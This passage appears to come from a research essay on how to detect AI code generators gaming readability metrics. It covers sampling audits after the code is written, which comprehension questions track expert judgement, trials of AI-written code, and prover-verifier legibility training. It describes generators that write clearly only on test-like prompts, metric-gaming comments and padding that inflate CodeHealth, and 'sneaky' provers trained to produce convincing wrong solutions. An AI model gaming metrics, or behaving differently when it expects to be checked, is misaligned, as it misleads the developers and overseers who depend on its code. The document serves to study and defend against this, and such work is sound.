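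If the team publishes the measure's definition only afterwards, readers may still suspect that it tried several measures and kept the one it liked. The team can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the definition before the generator writes any code. The hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the definition but lets anyone confirm later that the published version matches it.

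A team could also follow Kerckhoffs more closely by publishing its whole pool of measures and keeping secret only which ones are drawn, much as a cipher has a public design and a secret key. This makes the process easier to contest, but it lets developers optimize for the whole pool, as with rotated criteria in training.

Retiring measures uses up good ideas, and there may not be many. Long-term comparisons are still possible, because a team can store old code and score it again with every new measure. Exams don't allow this, since students change from year to year. A published measure also remains valid for code written before its publication.

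### Drawing the sample after the code is written

Hiding the measure helps less if the generator can tell which output the team will check. A fixed set of test tasks usually differs from ordinary work, for example in prompt wording or project size. If training rewards clear code on those tasks and an easily computed metric everywhere else, the model can learn to write clearly only where the prompt looks like a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Engineers who know which tasks count can cause the same problem by allowing more attempts on them or writing better prompts.

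Drawing the sample afterwards avoids both. The team stores all of the generator's normal output, then randomly selects functions to check. When the generator writes a function, nothing in the prompt or the project can indicate whether it will be checked, because the sample has not been drawn yet.

An audit has to sample from everything the generator wrote. Horikawa and colleagues selected commits by their messages, which suited their study of changes that agents presented as readability improvements. An audit that did the same would skip 99.7% of the agents' commits, and an agent could avoid it by wording its messages differently. The audit should also sample code as the generator first wrote it, including versions that developers later repaired or discarded. Otherwise it would partly measure how well the developers cleaned up.

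## Comprehension questions: which ones agree with expert engineers

An audit's result depends on which questions it uses to test whether people understand the sampled code. Researchers have measured comprehension in many ways, such as asking readers to predict an output or count loops, but have rarely checked which measures are reliable. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, compared 14 of these measures with the judgement of experienced engineers.

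### How the engineers ranked the code

Arvan and colleagues used eight Java methods from large open-source projects. Each had 18 to 22 lines and used only types from Java's standard library, so readers needed no knowledge of the project. All five engineers ranked `isValidProjectName` as the easiest or tied for easiest. One of the hardest was `atan2`, which calculates an angle from two coordinates. It contains the condition `n != n`, which looks impossible but is true when `n` is the special value "not a number".

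The engineers, each with at least ten years' experience, used the Delphi technique, in which experts judge independently, read each other's anonymous reasons and then revise. In the first round, they wrote down what each of the eight methods did and ranked the methods by difficulty. In the second, they saw where their rankings conflicted, and in the third they discussed the conflicts in an anonymous forum. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and then to 0.93. The engineers disagreed on the order of 13 of the 28 pairs of methods at the start and four at the end.

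Some of the engineers may have changed their rankings just to fit in. But their rankings already agreed fairly well before they had any contact, and comparing the student measures with each engineer's own final ranking gave much the same results.

The ranking consists of engineers' opinions, and nobody tested whether the engineers could predict what the methods return. Those opinions are a reasonable reference for ordinary code. But code that a generator has optimized to look clear might mislead engineers too, so a panel's ranking wouldn't show whether it is clear. The ranking is more useful for finding which questions track difficulty, and a team can then use those questions on optimized code.

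### Which questions matched the ranking

Arvan and colleagues then had 44 computer science undergraduates read all eight methods in random order and answer four questions about each one with the code still visible. The table shows the questions for `isValidProjectName` and how well the students' averages matched the engineers' ranking across all eight methods.

| Type | Question | Measure | Rank correlation |
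|---|---|---|---|
| Output | What does the method return for the name `al_`, given a maximum length of 10 and a set of valid symbols? | Time to answer | 0.86 |
| | | Time, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Summary | "What does this code snippet do?" | Time to write | 0.71 |
| Rating | "How easy or difficult was this task?" | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.64 |
| | "How easy or difficult was this snippet to understand?" | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.50 |
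| Syntax | "Is MAX_NAME_LENGTH used in a conditional expression?" | Time to answer | −0.21 |
| | | Correctness | −0.37 |

The time students spent reading before the first question also had a correlation of 0.50.

A correlation of 0.86 means the students' times put 26 of the 28 pairs in the same order as the engineers did. The task rating matched their order on 23. With only eight methods, a difference of three pairs could easily be chance, so the exact order of the better measures is uncertain. The contrast between output and syntax questions is much more certain.

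A reader can answer the syntax question by searching for a name, without following the logic. Neat formatting probably makes the search faster, so a generator that only tidied its code might score better on such questions. Arvan and colleagues advise caution with earlier experiments that relied on syntax questions, including one from 1988 on whether procedures or comments make programs more readable.

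Time was also a better measure than correctness, which fits Muñoz Barón and colleagues' explanation that people keep working on hard code until they get it right, so it takes them longer. Each method had only one output question, and a guess is right half the time if the method returns only true or false, as `isValidProjectName` presumably does.

Answering time also depends on the input. Tracing a loop that runs five times takes longer than tracing one that runs once, however clear the code is. This adds noise when comparing different methods, but it is less of a problem when comparing two versions of one function, because both groups of readers can get the same input.

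The experiment provides no evidence about gaming through comments or layout. Arvan and colleagues removed the documentation and any inline comments that could help with the questions, so the second parcel function would have lost all seven of its comments. They also ran every method through the same formatter, but kept the original names. Each method was short and stood alone, so the results also don't show how well these questions work on code spread over several files.

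### Students in place of professionals

About 90% of code-comprehension experiments from 2010 to 2019 included students, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than professionals. Students also read code differently from professionals. Arvan and colleagues cite eye-tracking research in which novices read code from top to bottom, while experts jumped to the parts that mattered. Still, ranking the methods by the students' output times gave almost the same order as the engineers' ranking. Arvan and colleagues conclude that researchers can keep using students as long as they choose reliable measures.

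This holds for averages over many students, but individual students' results varied more and agreed less with the engineers. Students who considered themselves better programmers than their classmates answered more of the output questions correctly but showed no clear difference in speed. This suggests that times depend less than correctness on who takes part.

Detecting gaming is harder than ranking these eight methods, because the methods range from a name check to trigonometry with special cases, while two versions of the same function may differ only slightly. The students' times also don't show how much time a professional would lose. A professional used to jumping around in code might hardly notice that a function has been split, or might lose more time than a student because names like `process_weight` don't help them decide where to jump. A team could test students first and then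 give a smaller set of the same questions to professionals.

### Readers who are confident and wrong

Output times measure how hard the code is to work through, but not whether readers wrongly believe they understand it, which Scalabrino and colleagues called deceptiveness. In their experiment, a reading counted as deceptive if the participant claimed to understand the method and then did badly on the three questions.

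De Silva and colleagues reused 440 of these readings and applied two versions of the rule. Participants claimed to understand the method in 304 readings. The published counts imply the following results for those 304.

| Correct answers | Readings | Deceptive, strict rule | Deceptive, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 72 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 138 | yes | no |
| 3 | 77 | no | no |

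Under the strict rule, 227 readings count as deceptive, which is 52% of all readings and 75% of those in which participants claimed to understand the code. Under the looser rule, 89 do, or 20% and 29%. The strict figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a participant could follow the logic and still miss the question about an identifier or an outside component for lack of background knowledge. Some may also have forgotten details because they could no longer see the code.

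Deceptiveness fits readability gaming closely because gaming adds the signs of clear code without making the code clearer. If readers rely on those signs, more of them will say they understand the code, but no more will answer correctly. Here is an invented example with 100 readings of each version.

| | Old version | Gamed version | Clearer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader claims to understand | 60 | 80 | 80 |
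| Claims to understand and answers correctly | 45 | 45 | 65 |
| Claims to understand and answers wrongly | 15 | 35 | 15 |

If a team only asked readers whether they understood, the gamed and clearer versions would score the same. Counting only correct answers would show that the gamed version is no improvement, but not that it misleads 20 more readers. The number of misled readers can also fall just because fewer people claim to understand, so a team should always report both numbers.

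Not all gaming will mislead readers. Someone who has to trace a price through three vaguely named functions may well notice that the code is confusing, and the damage would then show up as a longer answering time. Nobody seems to have compared deceptiveness with an expert ranking, and measuring it takes many readings because each one gives only a yes-or-no result.

The best evidence that comments can create false confidence comes from an experiment with assertions, lines of code that stop a program if a stated condition is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by language models and asked them to decide whether each assertion correctly described what the function does. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists share,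 without duplicates. A plausible but wrong assertion requires the result to keep duplicates from the first list, so it rejects the correct result, [1], for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4].

Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Comments explaining the assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. Average confidence was 3.99 without a comment and 4.25 with a flawed one. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with a flawed comment than with an accurate one.

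The flawed comments in this experiment added or left out conditions, while the accurate ones restated the assertion in words. Comments written to raise a comment-density score usually just repeat the code, so they are closer to the accurate ones. The result therefore shows that a comment can raise confidence without improving judgement, but not how strongly comments that just repeat the code do this.

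### Tests on code written with AI

Several experiments in 2026 tested people on code they had produced with an AI tool. They mostly measured how having a model write the code affects a programmer's understanding, rather than whether the code is clear, but they still help with choosing readers and questions.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one small Java method themselves and produce another with a chat model. For a third method, participants only read the task description. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each method, such as an off-by-one number or a reversed condition, and timed participants as they looked for them.

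| Code | Faults found | Seconds per fault, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 |
| Produced with the chat model | 80.0% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 |

The difference between the first two rows is only just statistically significant. The difference between the last two is much larger. The code's origin can't explain most of it, because a model had also written the unseen code for two of the three tasks. Participants were about twice as fast on model-written code when they had already worked with it. Code will therefore seem easier to understand if a team tests the developer who prompted for it instead of a newcomer, so readers in a gaming test should be new to the code.

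Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All of them then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, except for snippets shown in some questions. Agent users scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

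Two of the four question types tested whether students recognized parts of their code, one asked what a snippet was for, and one asked how the page would change if a snippet changed. Agent users did worse on every type except the last, which is the closest to predicting an output. Some of the overall gap may therefore come from weaker memory of the code rather than weaker reasoning about it. But each student answered only about three questions of the last type, too few to rule out a real difference.

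Balepur and colleagues also compared the agent users' scores with properties of their JavaScript code. Students whose code had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments scored better, whereas a comment-density score would rate sparsely commented code as less readable. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, and students who paid less attention may have accepted longer, more heavily commented code from the agent. In written feedback, some students said comments helped them find where to add a feature, but one added that the code was still hard to understand as a whole because they hadn't reviewed it.

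Saha, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers*, came closer to testing a generator that works toward a metric. They prompted a language model to restructure code so that no function had more than seven complexity points, with one point for each branch or loop and more for nesting. Among 20 first-semester students, self-reported understanding rose by 31.3% for identifying what functions do and by 22.0% for structural readability. The restructured code may be clearer, but code that only looked clearer could produce the same reports. Timed questions about the output of the original and restructured versions would help tell the two apart.

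### A test for two versions of the same code

Suppose a team samples eight tasks that the generator solved both before and after the optimization and confirms, as in a paired review, that the two solutions to each task return the same results. Readers should see the code as generated, with its comments, layout and helper functions, because the generator may have used any of these to raise its score.

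The team then runs the code on a range of inputs and turns some of the runs into questions, using the program's output as the correct answer. For the parcel function, one question could ask for the price of a 12-kilogram express parcel, which is 24, and another for the price at exactly 10 kilograms, which is 10. The second question checks whether the reader noticed where the higher rate starts. Drawing inputs at random from each branch of the code is best, because someone who picks them while looking at the two versions may favor one. Inputs that require difficult arithmetic mostly test the reader's arithmetic rather than their understanding of the code.

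People can answer some questions without reading the code. Balepur and colleagues checked for this by having two students answer 12 recognition questions without seeing the code. The students got 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. A team can check output questions the same way by showing people only the function's name and the input, then dropping any questions they can answer.

No reader should see both versions of a function, because the second would be familiar and the reader would already know the answer. One group reads the old versions of functions 1 to 4 and the new versions of functions 5 to 8, and the other group gets the reverse. Everyone reads four old and four new versions, so a fast reader lowers both average times equally.

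Each reader should see the functions in a random order. The students in Arvan and colleagues' experiment took about 16 seconds less on each successive method, with no clear loss of accuracy, probably because they got used to the format. If everyone read four old versions and then four new ones, they would be about a minute faster on each new version, even if the code had not improved. A practice function at the start reduces this effect, and the analysis should also account for each function's position.

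Readers press a button when they think they understand the function, and the first question then appears beside the code. The team records the reading time, the answering time and whether the answer is correct. The sum of the two times is a safer measure than answering time alone, because someone who studies the code longer before the question may need less time to answer it. The team still needs to record correctness, because readers who give up and guess are also fast. Since pressing the button is a claim to understand the function, the team can count the readers who make that claim and then answer wrongly. There will be fewer of them than in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment, because readers can still look at the code while they answer.

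A few very slow readers can dominate an average. De Silva and colleagues report that participants in Scalabrino and colleagues' data took from 3 to 1,649 seconds to decide whether they understood a method. Comparing the logarithms of the times reduces the influence of such extremes.

Readers must not use AI or run the code, since either would let them answer without understanding the code. Arvan and colleagues forbade AI tools and had researchers supervise the sessions in person. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot partly because participants in studies without AI often use it anyway. An unsupervised online test with output questions would have the same problem.

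If the visible metric has improved but readers in a large enough test are neither faster nor more accurate on the new versions, the generator has probably gamed the metric. An increase in confident wrong answers would be worse, because developers who believe they understand the code have less reason to check it.

### Quizzes attached to pull requests

Some developers already use comprehension questions in everyday work, usually on pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they become part of a project. *PR Quiz*, a tool by the developer dkamm for the code-hosting site GitHub, uses a language model to write a quiz about each pull request and can block the change until the reviewer passes. The launch post, *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request*, lists settings for the number of attempts and the smallest change that triggers a quiz. According to the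 post, reasoning models wrote better questions in limited testing.

*I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a similar tool, which sends the changed lines to Claude and gets multiple-choice questions back. An engineer at the software company Mergify built a daily quiz instead, with questions based on the project's test suite, after accepting a lot of code from Claude without remembering it well. The engineer got three of the first ten questions right.

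The test suite is a good source of questions because passing tests record what the program does. When a model writes both the question and the answer from the changed lines, it can misread the code, and a reviewer who understands the change would then fail the quiz.

Other teams ask for an explanation without a formal quiz. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 200 practitioners and found that, before reviewing an AI-written change, 59.5% asked for such things as the reasons behind it, a note of which parts AI had written, or a responsible human owner. One respondent didn't consider a mostly generated pull request ready for review if no human could explain or maintain it.

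These practices check whether a person understands a change, and they may make reviewers read more carefully. They are much less useful for checking whether the generator writes clear code. A reviewer who fails can study the code and try again, so almost any change will eventually pass, however badly written. Developers can also ask a chatbot for the answers, and authors who answer questions about their own pull requests already know the code.

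A team could still learn something from reviewers' first attempts by logging how long they take and how often they are correct. It can then see whether changes from a new version of the generator are harder to understand than earlier ones of similar size. This is weaker than comparing two versions of the same function, because both the changes and the reviewers will differ. But it uses real changes, with the comments and connections to other files that the experiment with the eight Java methods had to leave out.

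## Asking new developers to change the code: the Echoes of AI trial

Short comprehension questions test whether readers can follow code they are shown. At work, developers also have to find the right place in a codebase and change it without breaking anything else. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of work by asking developers to add a feature to code that strangers had written, some of them with AI help.

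### How the trial worked

The code was RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines. Borg and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Of 449 volunteers, 151 completed a task, and 95% of those were professional developers.

In phase 1, participants added a time criterion to the recipe search. They produced 39 solutions with AI assistants (mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor) and 37 without. In phase 2, 75 new participants each added a cost criterion to one of these solutions, working without AI. They were randomly assigned code written with AI help (40 people) or without it (35).

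Developers in phase 1 used AI assistants if they liked them, instead of being randomly assigned to use them. The group that used AI included more Java beginners, so a difference in phase 2 could come from the developers who wrote the code rather than from their tools. The researchers adjusted for this in part of their analysis.

Besides time, the researchers measured CodeHealth, the score that agents were trying to raise in *From Cosmetic to Structural*. It is a commercial metric from CodeScene, which employs Borg. Each file starts at 10 and loses points for code smells such as deep nesting, duplication and long conditions, down to a minimum of 1. A project's score is the average over its files, weighted by size. CodeScene calls a file healthy if it scores 9 or above. The researchers made the metric stricter for the trial, flagging methods at a cyclomatic complexity of 4 instead of 9.

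### What the trial found and what it could have missed

| Phase 2 result | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean self-rated productivity, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

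None of these differences is statistically significant. Despite the 37-minute gap, the times overlapped so much that a random person from the AI group would have finished faster than a random person from the other group only about 54% of the time.

The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the likely effect. They estimated that AI help in phase 1 made the next developer 12.6% faster if the original author was a habitual AI user, with a 95% interval from 46% faster to 33% slower. The probability of any speedup was 76%, but it fell below 40% with a pessimistic prior assumption, so the data were too weak to show whether AI help made the next developer faster or slower.

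The same analysis found that CodeHealth was 0.10 points higher (interval 0.02 to 0.19) for code that habitual AI users had written with AI, and this result held under different starting assumptions. The higher score came without a clear gain in speed, which could be a sign of gaming, but the interval for speed is so wide that the code may really have been easier to change.

Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in phase 2, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With 75, the difference had to be about 0.66 standard deviations for them to have the same chance. They conclude that the trial rules out large effects but not small or moderate ones. The interval excludes a slowdown of more than 38 minutes, or 22% of the control group's median. A generator whose code made the next developer 20% slower could therefore pass a check of this size.

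Even these figures may be slightly optimistic. The standard tests treat the 75 participants' results as independent, but the participants worked on only 51 different phase 1 solutions, so one especially confusing solution could have slowed down several people.

The CodeHealth interval is much narrower, but the score averages about 50 files and the median participant changed four. The search method could therefore have become much worse without moving the average far. Participants introduced an overlong condition in 18% of phase 2 solutions based on AI-assisted code, compared with 3% in the control group, typically by adding cost to an existing check on the search text and time. The control group, however, more often passed many simple values between methods (26% against 8%). These are two of many comparisons, but they show how the structure of the original code can influence the next change.

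The average also makes CodeHealth easy to game. The two phase 1 solutions with the highest scores, 9.12 and 8.88, added 3,094 and 10,788 lines with heavy AI use. About 90% of the larger addition was documentation comments, tests and a styling library. Suppose a project has 2,500 lines that score 8.3 and a generator adds another 2,500 that score 10. The project now scores 9.15 and counts as healthy, although every difficult method is still there. A team using CodeHealth should compare the same files before and after a change.

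### What a change task measures, and what it costs

Suppose the parcel function from the start has to add a surcharge of 3 for foreign parcels before it doubles the cost for express. In the first version, a developer adds a parameter and a check between two visible steps. In the second, the developer has to find out that `finalize_cost` does the doubling, add the surcharge in `process_weight` before that call, and pass the new value from one function to the other. A developer who adds the surcharge after the doubling will charge 27 instead of 30 for a 12-kilogram foreign express parcel. Asking developers what the current code outputs wouldn't show how easy this mistake is to make. In a larger project, the same problem can be spread over several files.

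This method takes a lot of time. At the median completion times, the 75 phase 2 sessions come to about 190 hours of work, and collecting the data for both phases took more than three months. The researchers assigned 225 people to phase 2 to get 75 valid solutions. Dropout can also bias the result, because people may give up more often on confusing code, and the completion times exclude those who quit. The trial assigned about three people to each phase 1 solution, so roughly a third finished in each group, and these similar rates give no sign of this bias.

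A lot of the measured time had little to do with the inherited code. Many participants had to learn the Java framework or struggled to set up their computers. Others didn't know how much to clean up before submitting. One spent 13 hours, while another reported needing less than five minutes for the actual code changes. Nearly half of the participants in the two phases took breaks, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with participants' own estimates. In phase 2, people who took breaks needed an estimated 2.7 times as long as those who didn't.

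All this makes differences in clarity hard to detect. If someone spends 30 minutes of a 150-minute session understanding the old code, code that takes 50% longer to understand adds only 15 minutes, or 10% of the session. A team can reduce the problem by providing a working environment, starting the timer after a practice task, and specifying exactly what counts as a finished change.

It also has to make sure both versions work equally well at the start. Balepur and colleagues gave their students 20 minutes to extend their tic-tac-toe pages without the agent, for example by adding a reset button. Students who had used the agent earlier understood their code less well but scored no worse on the extension. Their pages had been more complete to begin with, and once the researchers accounted for this, the chatbot group did better.

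*Echoes of AI* did not measure gaming, because nobody was optimizing the code for readability. It also dates from late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common, and no participant handed the whole phase 1 task to one. A team could turn it into a gaming check by having the generator write the phase 1 code, once before optimization and once after. The team would have to withhold the later change from the generator, which could otherwise prepare the code for that change alone. It would then assign developers to the versions at random. This design would also remove any bias from who chose to use AI.

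### Letting a model make the change

Models can make many such changes, and several benchmarks have them do so. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an agent gets 20 successive requests for the same codebase, each in a fresh conversation, and hidden tests grade the result. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks with 5 to 15 dependent steps. In *Needle in the Repo* (2026), the model also isn't told which aspect of maintainability is being checked, such as whether it reuses existing code or writes a second copy. An agent may do worse at later steps because the code is unclear, but also because the later requests are harder or the earlier code contains bugs.

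Comparing the same change from two starting points removes differences in task difficulty. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the bodies of functions in real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests. The agent then tried to resolve the same issue twice, starting once from its own version and once from the human one. It did worse on its own code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

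Changes to input checks or error handling predicted which of the two starting versions the agent would handle better, but differences in cyclomatic complexity, Cognitive Complexity, Halstead volume or length didn't. The rewritten code passed the tests but sometimes behaved differently from the human code in cases the tests didn't cover, for instance by returning a default value instead of raising an error.

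Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, also found that correctness mattered most. They had agents attempt 1,996 later tasks, starting from both the developers' earlier changes and the agents' own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes, but two-thirds of those starting points already failed earlier tests. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the agents had no measurable disadvantage.

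In these experiments, a model's failure was mainly a sign that the inherited code behaved wrongly or unexpectedly, which would cause problems for a human developer too. A model's success is much weaker evidence that people would understand the code. The model can read all three parcel functions at once, so a vague name like `process_weight` hardly hinders it. If the same model wrote the code, the coding habits in it may also be easier for the model to follow. Patel and colleagues didn't test people on the agent's code because recruiting enough developers wasn't feasible.

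*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing readability pressure. In it, agents repeatedly extend their own programs as new requirements appear. Prompts asking for better quality reduced the initial share of redundant code by up to about a third, but the code deteriorated just as fast afterwards, and correctness fell by 2.3 points. The cleaner start therefore didn't help the agents make later changes correctly, though people might still have found the code easier to read.

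### CodeHealth and models that restructure code

Some code that is hard for people is also hard for models. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues took 5,000 Python solutions to programming contest problems, half of them healthy by CodeHealth's standard. They asked seven AI systems to make the code more maintainable without changing what it does, then ran the tests. The table shows how often four of those systems broke a program.

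| System | Healthy code | Other code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

All five medium-sized models in the study broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. The differences for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were not significant, though the researchers tested these two on only 1,000 programs. Claude Code's breakage rates were low partly because it often did little more than rename variables and tidy the layout.

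CodeHealth was a poor guide to individual programs. The researchers built simple prediction rules from CodeHealth, program length and how hard the code was for the model to predict. Given one program that the model broke and one that it didn't, these rules rated the broken one as riskier only 54% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The link between CodeHealth and breakage may also partly reflect the difficulty of the contest problems, because a harder problem can lead to more nested code and more ways to break it. The researchers removed all comments, so the results can't show whether useless comments affect a model. No one had optimized the programs for CodeHealth, and doing so might weaken the link.

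If stronger models are less sensitive to messy code, models will become worse substitutes for human developers as they improve. A current model may make the foreign-parcel change correctly every time in both versions, so its success rate would be the same for both. The number of files it opens or the amount of text it generates might still differ, but nobody seems to have checked whether either measure correlates with the time people need.

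*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) suggests that people still do most of the later work on agent-written code. In its commit records, people made 87.7% of the 2,070 commits that modified such code, or 83.7% if commits naming an agent as co-author are counted as the agent's. Some of the commits attributed to people may include unrecorded AI help.

Researchers could test whether a model can substitute for people by having it add the cost criterion to the 51 RecipeFinder solutions that people extended in phase 2. If the model needed more effort on the solutions that took people longer, teams could use it to screen code before paying for human trials. But only one person was timed on most of those solutions, so this comparison would detect only a strong relationship.

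## Training for checkability and testing it on people: prover-verifier games

Using a model in place of human readers only works if code that is easier for the model is also easier for people. In an early experiment at OpenAI, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar assumption on school mathematics. The researchers trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, then showed the solutions to people whose judgements played no part in the training. They defined legibility as how easy a solution is to check, and measured it by how well people could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

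### Training for correct answers alone

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues first trained the large model with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was steepest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where people most need to check its work.

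Some of the extra errors may have been reasonable judgements. The instructions were to judge the whole solution, but only the final answer determined whether it counted as correct. Anyone who rejected a garbled derivation that ended in the right number was therefore marked wrong.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) later found a much smaller effect using an automatic legibility score. Training for correctness alone lowered the score by 2.1 points, while a method that also used several other models as listeners kept it high, at 94.1.

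### How the game works

The large model is the prover and the small one is the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues wanted the pair to be complete and sound. The pair is complete if the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and sound if the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. They proved that an idealized version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Real language models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the training can only approximate this result.

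Each round has three steps:

1. Collect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. Train a fresh copy of the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. Train a fresh copy of the prover against that verifier. The prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

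The prover's new solutions then go into the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round should fail in the next. The prover and the verifier train on separate halves of the problems.

The reward for the helpful role puts convincing the verifier ahead of being correct. The training program first subtracts the average score of all solutions to the same problem from each solution's score. A solution that scores 0.8 above average then earns 0.8 if it is right and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. Any solution below average gets −1, even if it is right. A wrong solution that scores 0.1 above average therefore loses only 0.1, while a right one that scores below average loses 1.

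Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier recognize the role without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could easily tell the roles apart throughout training with that reward, whereas with the reward they preferred it could do so in the first round but did hardly better than chance in the last.

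The size of the verifier also mattered. Most results come from a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training with a ten-thousandth was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote poorly. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they may also have chosen poor settings for these runs. Another possible reason is that a verifier of that size can understand badly written solutions.

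### What people could judge

For the main test, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 people, who made 15,983 judgements, each within 45 seconds. They judged solutions from the original model, from the model trained only for correctness at 3,000 and 7,000 steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of successive rounds. For each problem, the researchers took at most one right and one wrong solution from each of these models, and everyone saw a balanced mix. Participants couldn't use a calculator or take notes, and nobody told them whether their judgements were right. Each person worked for at most four hours, to limit learning and fatigue. The researchers excluded four people from the analysis because they did no better than chance.

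With each round of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been on the original model's solutions, although the prover solved many more problems. Its final solutions were therefore more legible than the correctness-only model's, but not more legible than the original model's.

Testing several checkpoints made this visible. A single test at the end would have shown no change from the original model and missed the improvement between rounds. The short time limit probably helped too, because people couldn't make up for a confusing solution by spending longer on it. The judgements took at most 200 hours in total, about as long as the 75 phase 2 sessions in the RecipeFinder trial.

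The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. People judged its solutions less accurately over the rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Participants judged the rounds in order over about a month, so their accuracy may have fallen because they grew tired. However, GPT-4's ratings of small parts of each solution are consistent with the pilot result. The average part became sounder while the worst part stayed very poor, which suggests that the flaws became more isolated.

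The same pilot tested a version of the game without roles, in which the prover's reward was just the verifier's score. Retraining the verifier each round generally made it harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. In the medical experiments, a stronger grader also resisted gaming better. Training against a grader that is harder to fool may still not make text easier for people to check.

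### The cost in correct answers

Training for legibility reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes the helpful prover's improvement as half of what correctness training achieved.

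Part of the loss may come from the setup. One model played both roles, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped toward the end of each round, possibly because the sneaky role was training the same weights to give wrong answers. The comparison also uses a correctness-only model that had trained long enough to become hard to read, whereas an earlier checkpoint would have been less accurate but more legible. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to decide when to stop training. A team could use a reader test to decide, but that test would no longer be held out.

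Kirchner and colleagues suggested using separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable, and Kim and Lee did this in February 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and it loses reward if it changes the answer. The translator also has an opposing role, as in the original game.

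On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A version of the original game that Kim and Lee built for comparison reached only 22.3%, but it used much smaller models than OpenAI's and a different training algorithm. They also point out that the tax may also arise because the prover in the original game has to write the checkable solution without working the problem out first.

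No people judged the translated solutions. Kim and Lee observed that they generally became shorter and better structured, but their published example shows that this isn't enough to make a solution easy to check. The problem asks how many books a library lent over two days, with 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. The translator's first version is wordy but adds 42 and 126 to get 168. The version from round 8 is much shorter, but it works out the 126 and then gives 168 without showing the addition. The faithfulness score can't detect this omission because it compares only the final answers.

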